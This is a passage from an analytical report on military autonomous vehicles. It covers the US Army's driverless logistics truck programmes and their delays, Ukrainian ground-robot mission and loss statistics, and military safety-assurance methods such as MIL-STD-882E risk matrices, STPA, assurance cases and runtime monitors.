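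Luber and Navas (2025), in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, present the change as a natural next step because the Army's prototypes had proved that convoys with unmanned trucks were feasible. The trials support that reading, but there had been little doubt about feasibility since 2017. The Army did not publicly cite poor reliability as a reason for the closure, but it also did not publish results good enough to justify keeping the system.

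### From three developers to one

The replacement kit is called the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System. In December 2023, the Army awarded a total of $14.8 million to Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems and Robotic Research, which later became Forterra. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) describes a three-phase plan. Each company would build four prototypes for demonstrations. Up to two companies would then enter formal Army testing with six trucks each, and the winner would increase its fleet from six trucks to 41 for the first unit.

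Forterra and Carnegie reached the second phase in autumn 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27*. The Army did not announce this, and it became public at an industry conference the following February. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* describes plans for second-phase testing that summer, as well as trials with soldiers of the 3rd Infantry Division and at a large exercise in California.

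By early May 2026, the Army had chosen Carnegie Robotics to provide the autonomy for its heavy logistics trucks (Defense Daily, *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*). Defense Daily's undated *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* must be older, because it describes the choice as still to come. On 18 May, the Army announced that it intended to award a single ten-year production contract (MySetAside, *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)*, 2026). On 3 June, it asked Carnegie alone for a proposal, due nine days later (SamSearch, *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)*, 2026). The Army does not appear to have announced a signed contract since.

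The expected delivery date has moved back and then forward. The earliest date below comes from slides by Kyle Bruner, the Army's project manager. The American fiscal year starts in October, so mid-fiscal 2027 is spring 2027 and early fiscal 2028 is late 2027.

| When officials gave the date | Expected delivery to the first unit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Bruner |
| February 2025 | Fiscal 2027 | Defense Daily |
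| 2026, before the choice of Carnegie | Early fiscal 2028 | Defense Daily |
| By early May 2026, after the choice | Mid-fiscal 2027 | Defense Daily |

The more recent of the two dates given in 2026 is therefore also the more optimistic. Choosing the supplier before summer may explain some of the improvement, but the programme has already slipped by about a year and could easily slip again.

### What testing remains

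The first unit will receive prototypes even if the Army awards a production contract. Major General Michelle Donahue said that final testing and full materiel release, the Army's formal decision to issue equipment, would still have to follow the choice of supplier (Roaten, *Budget delays to impact US Army Autonomous Transport Vehicle system fielding*). She also expected truck companies to carry 50 per cent more cargo over time while their trucks drove varied and unpredictable routes. Nobody has published a test of that expectation, which depends on how often the trucks stop and how many soldiers it takes to free them.

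The mileage and failure rates of the two finalists' trucks in formal testing are not public. If the old 15,000-mile requirement still applies, six trucks would have been enough to check it, each driving 100 miles a day for about 40 days without an abort.

The first unit could gather the missing evidence even faster. If its 41 trucks each drove 50 miles a day, they would pass the 2,000 miles reported from Fort Polk on the first day and reach 24,100 miles in 12 days. Those miles would count as a demonstration test only if the Army froze the software and the unit drove realistic routes without help from Carnegie's engineers.

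The kits also need suitable trucks, which the Army orders separately. They fit the PLS A2, a new version of the Palletized Load System with electronic controls (Shephard's *US Army to receive Oshkosh’s next-gen autonomy-ready trucks by December*). Roaten reports in *US Army pauses CTT acquisition plan* that the Army is reconsidering a programme to replace several trucks, including the Palletized Load System. If a different truck replaces it, engineers will have to fit the kit to new steering and brakes, and testers will have to repeat much of their work.

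### Convoys with German and British trucks

Germany's InterRoC project produced the most informative published result from a convoy trial. Shephard reports that five Rheinmetall and Oshkosh trucks drove 1,051 km (653 miles) autonomously over two weeks at the Grafenwöhr training area in Bavaria. They climbed a 40 per cent slope and ran for more than 75 minutes without manual intervention. The convoy stretched to 1,100 m, so the gaps between trucks averaged roughly 260 m, well beyond the 150 m in the American requirements.

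InterRoC's organisers measured the time between interventions, which the American programmes have not published. But 75 minutes appears to be the longest stretch without an intervention, and an army planning a convoy needs the average. Rheinmetall's following truck also carried a backup driver, much as RAND recommended, so any problem probably lasted less time than it would have with an empty cab.

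Britain and the United States tested a convoy of two American Humvees, two American medium trucks and two British HX-60 trucks at Camp Grayling, Michigan. Small robots and drones then carried the supplies towards the front. A British official said that three years of joint work had given "significant insight" into the technology's reliability and maturity, but the U.S. Army's account includes no figures.

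The trials in Bavaria and Michigan are useful evidence that a kit can be transferred to another country's truck. They are weaker as independent confirmation that the technology works, because the United States supplied the kits for both the German and British trucks.

### Driverless vehicles on American bases

In November 2026, the Army began testing commercial self-driving cars and vans on its own bases. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes five company teams competing for up to $30 million in prizes at Fort Benning and Fort Hood. The Pentagon has more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks that such vehicles might replace. Soldiers drive many of them to take recruits to training or deliver food and water to field exercises.

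At Fort Benning, people first map the approved routes by driving the vehicles around them. The companies then test the software with a safety driver aboard before running the vehicles with nobody inside. The routes avoid the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds. Development and safety tests were due to run until the end of the year, so there is no failure rate yet.

As with robotaxis, fixed routes and premade maps make this much easier than driving a supply convoy in war, so the pilot could lead to routine driverless use before the convoy programme does, even though the pilot started years later. Success would free soldiers for other work, but the Army would learn little from it about whether a Palletized Load System truck can follow its leader through dust without satellite navigation.

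### Why a decade of trials has not produced a fleet

A lack of money explains some of the delay. In early 2025, Congress had not passed a defence budget, and Donahue warned that fielding might take 24 months instead of 12 to 18 if the Army couldn't pay for the final choice of supplier. But the sums were small by military standards, so the Army could probably have found more money if it had considered the trucks urgent.

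Changing requirements had a modest effect. The number of followers per leader was three to seven in 2015, rose to a goal of nine in 2021, and fell to four in Bruner's 2024 slides, but the basic job of following a crewed truck hardly changed. The Army also kept asking for waypoint driving and teleoperation, which its own engineers had already built into their trucks.

Changes of programme and supplier caused further delays. Robotic Research's kit replaced Lockheed Martin's, and Robotic Research then had to compete for the replacement programme and lost to Carnegie. Each change may have brought better technology, but miles driven with the old supplier's software could not count towards the new supplier's. The seven-year plan that the Army rejected in 2017 would have ended in 2024. It might have failed too, but the faster programme closed in 2023 and a new competition followed.

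Reliability is the hardest factor to judge because the Army has published so little about it. A related vehicle did reach production, which is one argument against blaming immature technology. Army engineers worked on the self-driving version of the Marine Corps' missile launcher, which Luber and Navas describe as one of the Pentagon's few autonomous vehicles in production. However, a launcher that occasionally needs help may still be worthwhile, whereas one stopped follower truck can hold up a whole convoy.

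The most likely explanation is that the lack of good evidence about reliability made the restarts easy. If Expedient Leader-Follower had driven 24,000 miles without an abort, its managers would have had a strong case for production in 2023. With a few thousand miles and several software versions, they could show that soldiers liked the idea and that the trucks usually followed the lead vehicle. Both were also true of the commercial alternatives.

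The Army has begun another supply project. Molinelli (2026), in *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, reports that in August the Army chose five companies, including Carnegie, to develop a medium-sized autonomous vehicle for dangerous delivery routes. No unit had yet received the 41 heavy trucks at that time.

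## What does wartime use show about reliability?

Ukraine's forces recorded 31,398 missions with uncrewed ground vehicles in October 2026, when no ordinary American unit had yet received self-driving supply trucks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that soldiers steer most of these small Ukrainian robots remotely, and nobody appears to have published the share that drive themselves. The Ukrainian record is therefore useful evidence about chassis, batteries, control links and survival under fire, but it contains very little about driving software.

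### Who counts the missions

The monthly totals come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Units log each mission in Delta, the military's battlefield information system, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology body, verify it, according to the state news agency Укрінформ's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that each successful mission earns the unit points to spend on new equipment. Units therefore have good reason to report successes but none to report failures, so the number of attempts behind October's total is unknown and could be 32,000 or 60,000.

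The total rose every month from January to October, but until May nearly all of the growth came from more units taking part. The unit counts below come from The Insider's *Robots in arms* and Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

| Month | Missions | Units using ground robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 2,900 | 67 | 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
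| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

The number of missions per unit didn't rise between January and May, though it should have if the robots had become much more reliable. However, many units were new to the robots and may have pulled the average down. Some of the earlier increase may also come from better record-keeping, since the government announced points for supply missions only in September 2025.

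It is unclear which missions the ministry counts. Ukrinform describes them as supply and evacuation, while dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026) calls the same series "combat and logistical". In the only published breakdown, Major Volodymyr Rovenskyi of the army command put supply and evacuation at 47 per cent of missions and engineering work at about 25 per cent, with combat and special tasks making up the rest. The 47 per cent figure is old, since Small Wars Journal (2025) quoted it in September 2025. Farrell reports that the vast majority of missions are now simple supply runs.

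Orders have grown quickly too. Modern War Institute's *Networked for war* puts deliveries at 2,000 vehicles in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. *Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах* (2026), in the government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр, reported in July that the state had contracted more than 22,000 for 2026. Ukraine's plan for 2026 was 50,000, but deliveries lagged well behind. By mid-May, units had placed just over 3,000 orders through the ministry's online marketplace and received about 1,000 vehicles.

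### How long a vehicle lasts

The Insider reports that supply robots near Pokrovsk, one of the most heavily watched parts of the front, survived an average of two trips, but it doesn't name who counted. Robot Today's *Future warfare*, a weaker source, puts the typical life at seven or eight trips before the robot is hit or breaks down. A soldier quoted in Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said one Termit, a small tracked carrier, made 18 trips in a month.

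These figures cannot all describe the same conditions. If a robot had an even chance of being lost on each trip, only about one in 260,000 would survive 18 trips. But the counting method could also explain part of the difference. Suppose ten robots make 40 trips in total, and the enemy destroys five of them after two trips each. The destroyed robots lasted two trips on average, yet the fleet made eight trips for every robot lost. An average that leaves out the robots that had survived when the count stopped, whose lifetimes statisticians call censored, is too low. The Pokrovsk figure may be such an average.

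Across the whole front, robots must typically have lasted more than two trips. If each had lasted only two, October's missions would have used up about 15,700 robots, 71 per cent of the number contracted by July for the entire year. At seven or eight trips each, the missions would have used up about 4,200, roughly a month's supply at 50,000 a year.

Mission success rates are even harder to find. In November 2025, a medical battalion rescued a soldier who had been wounded 33 days earlier, after six failed attempts in which six robots were lost. The robot that succeeded, an armoured model called MAUL, drove 64 km, 37 of them after a mine had damaged a wheel. *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* (Kohanets) reports on a far larger sample of more than 18,000 missions in one corps over a year. The corps announced how many wounded it had evacuated and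 how much cargo it had moved, but these totals don't show how many attempts failed.

Counts of losses are no more consistent. The websites Oryx and Válka.online, which count losses shown in published photographs and videos, had found 207 lost Ukrainian ground robots by 1 April 2026. Ukraine's units logged 24,543 missions in the first three months of 2026 alone. If the 207 were all of the losses, each robot would have lasted well over 100 missions, which no account from the front supports. Ukraine's figures for Russian losses also conflict. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 stood at only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026). A robot can be hit, repaired and hit again, so the two figures may measure different things.

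### Fire, lost links, mud and breakdowns

Nobody appears to have published a count of losses by cause, so the evidence consists mostly of what individual soldiers and officials have said.

Enemy fire is clearly a major cause of failure. In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, the medical company commander Maksym Shtrul describes an attack on one robot by artillery and about 15 first-person-view drones, which operators steer into a target by video. Slow travel gives the enemy more time to attack. The Termit that made 18 trips spent 88.5 hours on the move, almost five hours per trip.

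A robot under remote control is also useless without its link. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls stable communications the critical constraint. Some links fail without enemy action. Soldiers described antennas shaking loose and radio controls failing when a friendly drone flew nearby. Ukrainian units usually steer their robots through the Starlink satellite network. When Russian units lost access to it in February 2026, most went back to radio, and their robots regularly lost the signal in low ground.

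Other robots get stuck. Wet black soil clogs their wheels and tracks, and Shtrul describes bomb craters five metres deep appearing on routes his team had planned. Breakdowns include overheated electronics, weak components and flat batteries. On one model, driving could trip the safety cut-off switch.

In practice, these causes often combine. A robot may bog down in mud, drain its battery trying to get out and then sit in the open until a drone destroys it. A scorer who recorded only the last event would blame enemy fire, and an engineer relying on that record would add armour when the robot needed better tracks.

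A robot that breaks down undamaged can put soldiers in more danger than one the enemy destroys, because soldiers may go out to recover it. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walking several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover robots that have flat batteries or are stuck in mud. Some brigades reduce this danger by sending another robot to tow the stranded one.

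### Armed robots and publicity

Russia found some of these problems earlier, when it tested the Uran-9, a tracked robot armed with a cannon and missiles, in combat in Syria in the 2010s. The tests exposed faults in the robot's control range, sensors and running gear. According to The Insider, Russia applied what it learned from its robots in Syria to later models such as the Kuryer, now one of its most common. Control range is still a weakness. Some Russian operators have to stay close to their robots, which defeats much of the purpose of removing the crew.

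Armed robots attract more publicity than supply robots, but counting announced attacks would reveal almost nothing about their success rate because each government announces the attacks that suit it. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian robots and drones had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry. That autumn, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines near Lyman. Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). News of this attack came from the Russian side, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*.

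Better records may exist in restricted form. JALLC, NATO's centre for collecting military lessons, keeps its full 2025 report on the war on a classified portal.

### Repair and redesign at the front

In Ukraine's version of "test, analyze, and fix", soldiers do much of the work. Nazar, who commands a ground robot unit in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* that many models do well in controlled trials and then fail on their first combat mission. Mykyta Puz, a technology liaison with the Azov Corps, says that units have to modify almost every model before they can use it. The 93rd Brigade fits all its robots with a standard control board that it designed, and uses only about ten models that it trusts.

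These changes can be quick. The maker of the Ravlyk, a heavy carrier, replaces wheels at its own expense so that users wait a week for the repair instead of a month. It is less clear how quickly factories change their designs, because nobody has published how long it takes to go from the first report of a fault to a corrected production model. Soldiers say that the best ways of using the robots go out of date in about six months, so a fix that took a year might come too late to be useful.

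Faults appear much faster at the front than in a planned growth programme, but the evidence is spread more thinly across models. Nazar estimates that about 150 models are in use. If they had shared October's missions equally, each would have made about 209. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions would have had only a 19 per cent chance of appearing on any given model that month. If all the missions had used a single model, the fault would have appeared about 31 times. Because a few popular models carry out a large share of the missions, their makers learn about faults faster than an equal split would allow, while other makers learn more slowly.

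Units at the front also cannot retest a fix under known conditions. The weather and the number of enemy drones change from week to week, so an improved robot may still be lost or break down sooner than the old one. A fix made by one brigade may never reach another. Fixing faults at the front probably works well for those that stop a robot on its first trip, but poorly for rare ones.

One advantage of the Ukrainian system over planned growth is that soldiers can choose another product. They spend the points they earn on robots from a government marketplace, which grew from ten models in September 2025 to about 90 in 2026. A maker whose robots keep failing should eventually lose its customers. In August 2026, the state began its first purchase of ground robots to specifications set by the ministry (Mukhina (2026), in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*).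 Common specifications could make results from different units easier to compare.

Vehicles still need testing before delivery. According to an interview in Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*, systems built far from the battlefield without rigorous testing are likely to fail there. Nazar complains that trials are too gentle. Longer routes, wet soil and hours of continuous driving would expose some of the same faults without risking a delivery.

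### When an unreliable vehicle is worth using

In parts of the Pokrovsk sector, robots carried about 90 per cent of supplies, according to a Ukrainian corps headquarters, even though each lasted only two trips on average. Accepting such losses makes sense if the alternative is to send soldiers.

Suppose a robot costs $C$, the army loses it on a fraction $q$ of trips, and it delivers its load on a fraction $p$. The expected cost of robots per delivery is

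$$\text{cost per delivery} = \frac{qC}{p}$$

The example below rests on these assumptions:

- A robot costs $17,000, near the middle of Robot Today's price range.
- It carries 200 kg, which ten soldiers would otherwise carry on foot at 20 kg each.
- In the first two cases, half of the losses happen before the robot delivers. The third is an invented extreme, in which the army loses four robots in five before they deliver and the rest deliver and return.
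- A soldier's death costs the state $340,000, The Insider's conversion of Ukraine's compensation payment.

The last column gives the risk of death per soldier per trip at which carrying the load on foot would cost the state as much as using robots.

| Assumed conditions | Robots lost per trip | Trips that deliver | Robot cost per delivery | Break-even risk to each soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lasts 7.5 trips | 13% | 93% | $2,400 | 1 in 1,400 |
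| Robot lasts 2 trips | 50% | 75% | $11,300 | 1 in 300 |
| Four in five fail to arrive | 80% | 20% | $68,000 | 1 in 50 |

Where drones destroy half of all robots, a soldier on foot very probably faces a risk greater than 1 in 300. Compensation also greatly understates the value of a life, and any higher value would favour the robot even more. The calculation leaves out lost cargo, batteries and the operators' time, and including them would favour using soldiers.

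The formula works the same way whether a drone destroys the robot or its electronics burn out. Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line* describes an evacuation that covered 24 km. If each trip were that long, a robot that lasted two trips would travel about 30 miles, one-eightieth of the 2,400 miles that the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle had to achieve between mission failures. A vehicle that broke down so often would fail any peacetime test, but under these assumptions it would still be worth using.

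Soldiers are still exposed to danger when they have to recover stranded robots. If three-quarters of trips deliver their load, and one in ten leaves the robot stranded so that two soldiers have to walk out and fetch it, each delivery takes about 0.27 soldier-trips. Carrying the load by hand takes ten, so the robot reduces exposure by a factor of about 37. If the real alternative were two soldiers in a pickup truck, the factor would be only about 7.5. An army that has to recover its robots may therefore save fewer people than it expected.

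Commanders also have to be willing to lose the robots. The Insider reports that Russian commanders fear losing expensive equipment, and that some find it easier to risk a soldier. Yet robots are cheaper to lose in Russia too, where the payment for one soldier's death would buy 15 to 17 Kuryer chassis.

Evacuation is a harder case because the wounded soldier may die if the robot fails on the way back. The head of the Khartiia brigade's ground robot unit calls robotic evacuation a last resort and says reliability is still not at the highest level. But CEPA's *Mechanical medics transform Ukraine’s frontline* describes a crewed rescue in which a drone strike killed the driver, and later attempts to reach the same casualty injured six more soldiers. A robot with a poor chance of success can still be the best choice when soldiers cannot reach the casualty.

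Treating vehicles as expendable is harder to justify the more expensive they are, or when one that stops can hold up others, as a truck in a convoy can.

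## How is a driverless military vehicle shown to be safe?

An army can choose to lose cheap robots but not the soldiers and civilians around them, so safety is a separate question from reliability. A truck that halts for every bush is unreliable, yet it may never hurt anyone. If trucks failed only once every 10,000 miles but hit a person in one failure out of ten, a company of 60, each driving 5,000 miles a year, would hit about three people a year. Those trucks would still be four times as reliable as the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle had to be.

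Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe what separate reviews can miss. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts meet their reliability targets without realising that malicious sensor data could make the robot move dangerously.

Test driving alone can seldom show that serious accidents are rare enough, so engineers also list the ways the vehicle could hurt someone, reduce each risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

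### A soldier in the grass

American programmes follow the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard from 2012. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the current version. A hazard, in the standard's terms, is a condition that could lead to death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. Engineers give each hazard a severity:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
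- Critical: a permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible: anything less.

They then estimate how likely the accident is and read the risk level from a matrix. The numerical limits in this table are examples from the standard's appendix, and a programme may set its own.

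| Probability in one vehicle's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

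The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, decides whether to accept Serious risks, and the service's acquisition executive decides on High risks. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equal rank to the deciding official must also formally agree.

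A follower truck's software might fail to detect a soldier lying in grass in its path. This could kill the soldier, so the hazard is Catastrophic. Its probability can be estimated by assuming that the truck comes upon someone lying in its path once a year for 15 years, and that the software misses one such person in 100. If nine in ten of those missed get clear, or somebody else stops the truck in time, the chance of a death during the truck's life is about 15 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.015. That makes the accident Probable and the risk High.

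A thermal camera that cut misses to one person in 1,000 would reduce the probability to 0.0015, but the risk would still be High. At one miss in 2,000, the risk would drop to Serious. It would reach Medium only if the software missed no more than about one person in 1.5 million. It could never reach Low, because no hazard that can kill someone is rated Low in the matrix. Testers would need about 6,000 independent encounters without a miss to demonstrate even the one-in-2,000 rate with 95 per cent confidence.

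A risk that looks small for one truck may be large across a fleet. If each truck has a 0.00075 chance of killing someone during its life, a fleet of 360, the number the US Army planned in 2021, has a 24 per cent chance of killing at least one person. An official who considered only the figure for one truck could accept the fleet's risk without realising how large it is.

Engineers have to try the most effective remedies before weaker ones. Ideally they would remove the hazard, for example by keeping the trucks on fenced roads. If that is impossible, they can redesign the truck to drive more slowly in grass, or add a device such as a bumper that triggers the brakes on contact. Warning devices come next, although a horn or flashing light may reveal a convoy to the enemy. Training and procedures, such as orders not to lie near vehicle tracks, come last, and the standard advises against relying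 on them alone for hazards that could kill.

### How freely the software acts

The software's miss rate is the least certain number in this calculation. *MIL-STD-882E* states that the probability of a software function failing is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers therefore also rate the software by how much control it has, and combine that rating with the severity of the hazard to decide how much analysis the software needs.

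| Software control category | What the software can do | Analysis required if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Control hazardous equipment when nobody and nothing can reliably step in | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control it while an independent safeguard has time to step in | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issue commands that a person or another system must complete | Requirements, architecture and design |
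| 4. Influential | Inform decisions, without the operator having to act to prevent an accident | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | None |

The first four categories also require in-depth safety testing for such a hazard. If a programme skips work that the first two categories require, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The manager must then either pay for the work or ask for acceptance of a High risk.

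A follower moving at 10 m/s reaches a soldier 15 m away in 1.5 seconds. An operator watching delayed video could not reliably stop it, so its braking software belongs in category 1. With an attentive driver in the cab, the software might belong in category 2. The required analysis is the same, because the standard already requires the most analysis for a deadly hazard in category 2. A programme could therefore remove the driver, the last safeguard, without the table requiring more software analysis.

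Examining the code also reveals less about a neural network than about ordinary software. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes efforts by the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command to adapt risk assessment and release procedures to AI.

Until engineers have better evidence, they can assume that the software will fail. Slides from an NDIA conference quote a handbook rule for fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident. Engineers must set the probability of a software error to one unless analysis supports a lower figure. In the slides' example, the software would then fail to detect any soldiers, and each truck would kill an average of 1.5 people during its life. The assumption is crude, but it forces designers to find protection that does not depend on the same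 software.

### Dangerous commands without a broken part

A fault tree starts from failures, but an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents, and Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases it on a broader account of what causes accidents. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, here a soldier's death. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the truck, showing that the convoy commander directs the lead driver, the follower's software copies the leader's route, and a remote operator can release a stopped truck. The diagram also shows the information that flows back, such as lidar data and video.

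Next they ask how each command could be dangerous. STPA has four categories, applied here to the brakes.

| How a command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The software does not brake for the soldier |
| Someone or something gives it when it causes harm | The truck brakes for a harmless bush while under fire |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The truck brakes when it is already too close to stop |
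| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The truck moves off when the soldier disappears below the sensor's view |

Finally, engineers work out why each command might occur. The truck may correctly stop for the soldier, but an operator supervising nine trucks sees only grass on the video and tells it to continue, even though no part of the system has broken. The truck may have stopped for 20 harmless bushes that morning, and after telling it to continue each time, the operator expected another bush. Engineers may also have made the software less cautious during development because soldiers complained about needless stops. That change would have raised the reliability figure but made this accident more likely.

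The Department of Defense cites a case study by Bowers and Thomas, whose team applied STPA to test flights of a neural-network-controlled uncrewed aircraft. The team found 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and software, that were missed by the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews the aircraft had already passed. These findings were followed by 49 changes to the test procedures. Another expert team might have found many of the same issues with a different method, so the case study does not show how much of the benefit came from STPA itself.

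The results are also qualitative, so an official can't tell directly from them whether a risk is Serious or High. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposes a risk matrix that uses the effectiveness of the safeguards instead of probability. This avoids inventing a failure rate for software, but someone still has to judge how effective each safeguard is.

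Convoys may need an extended version of STPA. Baumgart and Punnekkat argue in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that STPA suits a single, unchanging system but works poorly for behaviour that emerges when connected machines work together. For example, each truck might brake correctly for the one ahead, but the delays could add up until the ninth truck runs into the eighth. The Department of Defense lists extensions of STPA for coordinated vehicles.

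### From a list of hazards to an argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or dependable for a stated use. The people who write it break one broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. They should also list possible defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence irrelevant.

The outline below is one possible case for the claim that a follower driving at up to 5 m/s in knee-high grass by day will stop before it reaches a person lying in its path.

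| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors register the person at least 10 m away | Runs towards heated dummies in many positions | Real soldiers are cooler or better hidden than the dummies |
| The software treats the person as an obstacle | Results from people and places absent from the training data | Engineers have retrained the software since the test |
| The truck stops within 10 m | Braking tests at full load on wet and dry ground | The truck meets ice or carries a heavier load |
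| The operator does not override a correct stop | Trials with one soldier supervising nine trucks | Tired operators release trucks without looking |

Engineers can respond to a defeater by running another test, changing the truck or narrowing the claim. If they have no braking results for ice, they can exclude ice from the operating conditions. Commanders then learn from the safety case that the truck has not been shown to brake safely on ice, not only that it is "safe".

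Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, want to combine in one argument the safety, cybersecurity and performance evidence that separate teams now review. They suggest reusing existing documents to avoid repeating tests. Their claim covers the system's whole life, so a programme has to check it again when the software or the environment changes.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases take a lot of work, become intricate for complex systems, and make overall confidence hard to calculate. A weak case can look strong because each of its claims is convincing on its own. In the example, someone who was 95 per cent sure of each of the four supporting claims, and thought them independent, would be only 81 per cent sure that all four were true.

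### When a safety case is only paperwork

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people may write them to defend a decision they have already made. Someone who has to argue that a vehicle is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. The pressure to find that evidence grows if the army has signed a contract and promised a delivery date.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the type, but it failed to identify the serious fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The review also criticised the independent adviser, so adding an outside reviewer is not enough on its own.

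Supporters of assurance cases reply that the problem is writing them late and uncritically. The Department of Defense recommends developing the case alongside the vehicle and recording the challenges to each claim. The alternatives can be abused in the same way. An engineer under pressure could lower the miss rate in the earlier calculation from one in 100 to one in 2,000, and a reader of the matrix would see only the word "Serious". An assurance case would at least have a place to record the evidence for the new number.

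That reply is convincing only if a reviewer can delay the vehicle over an unanswered defeater. A safety case that has never led anyone to change the design, lower a speed limit or postpone a trial is probably just paperwork.

### Runtime assurance and the limit of rollover

While testing and argument take place before a mission, runtime assurance protects people during it. A simpler, trusted monitor overrides the driving software when the vehicle nears a safety limit. The Department of Defense describes the monitor as a deterministic wrapper, meaning that it responds by fixed rules whatever software it surrounds. If engineers isolate the monitor's code, they can retrain the driving software without changing the monitor. They still have to test the monitor, and the department says that defining a safety boundary that depends on many conditions at once is a significant challenge.

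Many path planners limit sideways acceleration to stop a vehicle from rolling over in a fast turn. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* tested a planner of this kind on a military buggy that could withstand about 5.0 m/s² of sideways acceleration before tipping. The ground had only enough grip for about 3.9 m/s², so the tyres would slide before the buggy reached the limit, and the rule could never take effect. A ridge or rut could still tip the buggy over.

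The study's new planner instead tracks how much energy it would take to tip the vehicle. The buggy reaches its tipping point when its centre of mass is directly above the wheels on one side. On level ground, ignoring the suspension, the energy needed is

$$U = Mg\left(\sqrt{h^2+\left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^2}-h\right)$$

where $M$ is the buggy's mass, $g$ is gravity, $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $w$ is the distance between the left and right wheels. With the study's figures of 969 kg, 0.67 m and 1.28 m, the centre of mass has to rise about 26 cm, which takes about 2,400 joules. On a 20-degree side slope it has to rise only about 8 cm, and the energy falls to about 740 joules. A bump that is harmless on the flat could then roll the buggy over.

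The rollover limit is part of the planner, so it is not runtime assurance in the strict sense, but a separate monitor would need the same kind of boundary. On a powerful laptop, the planner simulated about 200,000 four-second steering sequences, 80 times a second, and chose the one with the lowest penalty. On the older laptop in the buggy, it ran about eight updates a second. Nearing the rollover limit adds a heavy penalty, but the planner may still cross the limit if every alternative has a higher penalty.

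The researchers ran 9,900 simulated trials, half with each planner. These covered three routes, 11 speeds from 5 to 10 m/s, and three levels of terrain detail. With the new planner, the vehicle rolled over less often wherever the rollover rates clearly differed. It also reached the goal without a collision or rollover more often in 52 per cent of the combinations of route, speed and terrain detail, less often in 8 per cent, and equally often in the rest. Both planners did badly at the highest speeds.

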